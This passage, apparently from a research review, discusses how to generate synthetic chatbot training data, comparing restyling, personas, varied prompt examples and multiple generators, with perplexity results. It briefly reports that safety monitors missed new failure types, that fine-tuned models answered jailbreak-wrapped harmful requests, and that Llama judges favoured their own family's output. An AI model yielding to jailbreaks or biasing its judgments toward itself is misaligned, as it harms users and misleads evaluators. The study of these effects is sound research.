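Setting the style in the prompt worked best in the customer-message study. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues also tried changing the style after the messages were generated. They had a language model paraphrase messages from real users, then trained a second model to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. The second model made new machine-written messages resemble real ones much more closely. But in three of four comparisons, classifiers trained on these restyled messages did worse than classifiers trained on messages whose style was set in the prompt.

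Restyling can also change the correct answer. One of these models changed what the customer wanted in about 7% of messages. In the leap-year data, such a change could add a reason to an objection that is supposed to have none. If the developer sets styles in advance, the users who are right need the same range of styles as the users who are mistaken. If only the mistaken users write in slang, the chatbot may learn to contradict people who use slang.

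Some developers give each example a *persona*, an invented author with a job and a background. Persona Hub, a 2024 collection, offers a billion of them. A persona can change what the user talks about, how the user writes, or both. Results from Abbasiantaeb and colleagues suggest that a persona will help more if it changes how the user writes, though the team did not compare its method with Persona Hub.

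Examples in the generator's prompt also shift its output. When Fortier and colleagues replaced three well-known metaphors in the prompt with metaphors about nature, the base model used more images such as mist and seeds. Unusual examples reduced the repetition moderately. A fixed set of examples can therefore replace one repeated pattern with another, and changing the set from draft to draft should work better.

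The evidence for starting from real conversations is weak. The restyling models learned from real users, but on the travel company's data, a model trained on a ready-made collection of style changes did better than those trained on data from the company's own customers. Feng and colleagues' training set started from prompts written by people, with machine-written replies, and the monitors still missed most of the new kinds of failure. The researchers did not also train monitors on machine-written prompts, so this result shows only that real prompts are not enough.

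To test the use of several generators, Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on about 15,000 general questions. The answers came from a Llama model alone, from four models of similar size, or from people. They measured how predictable the fine-tuned models' output was to the original model, using *perplexity*, which is 1 for perfectly predictable text and higher for more surprising text.

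| Source of the answers in training | Perplexity of the 8B model's output |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.30 |
| One small generator | 1.26 |
| Four small generators | 1.38 |
| People | 2.68 |

Using four generators reversed the narrowing, but closed only about 6% of the gap with the model trained on human answers. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that different models write alike. The models trained on four generators were also better at predicting human text than those trained on one. However, the single generator was always a Llama model, from the same family as the model being trained. Testing a single generator from another family would show whether the improvement came from using more generators or only from using an unfamiliar one.

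The effect on safety was mixed. The training questions were ordinary ones, so any loss of safety was a side effect. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the fine-tuned models harmful requests combined with jailbreaks and counted the answers that were both harmful and high quality. Of these answers from the four versions of the 8B model, 36% came from the version trained on one generator, compared with an equal share of 25%. Among the versions of the 70B model trained on four generators, those trained on larger generators gave more dangerous answers. The researchers suspect that large models from different companies teach conflicting rules about what to refuse.

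The judge in these tests was Llama 3.1 70B. In a separate experiment, Schaffelder and Gatt found that Llama models preferred their own summaries to those of other models and people. The judge may therefore have overrated the quality of answers in Llama's style, which would also exaggerate the danger from the versions trained only on Llama's answers. Similarly, if a developer's judge comes from the same family as the generator, it may keep the drafts that sound most like the generator.
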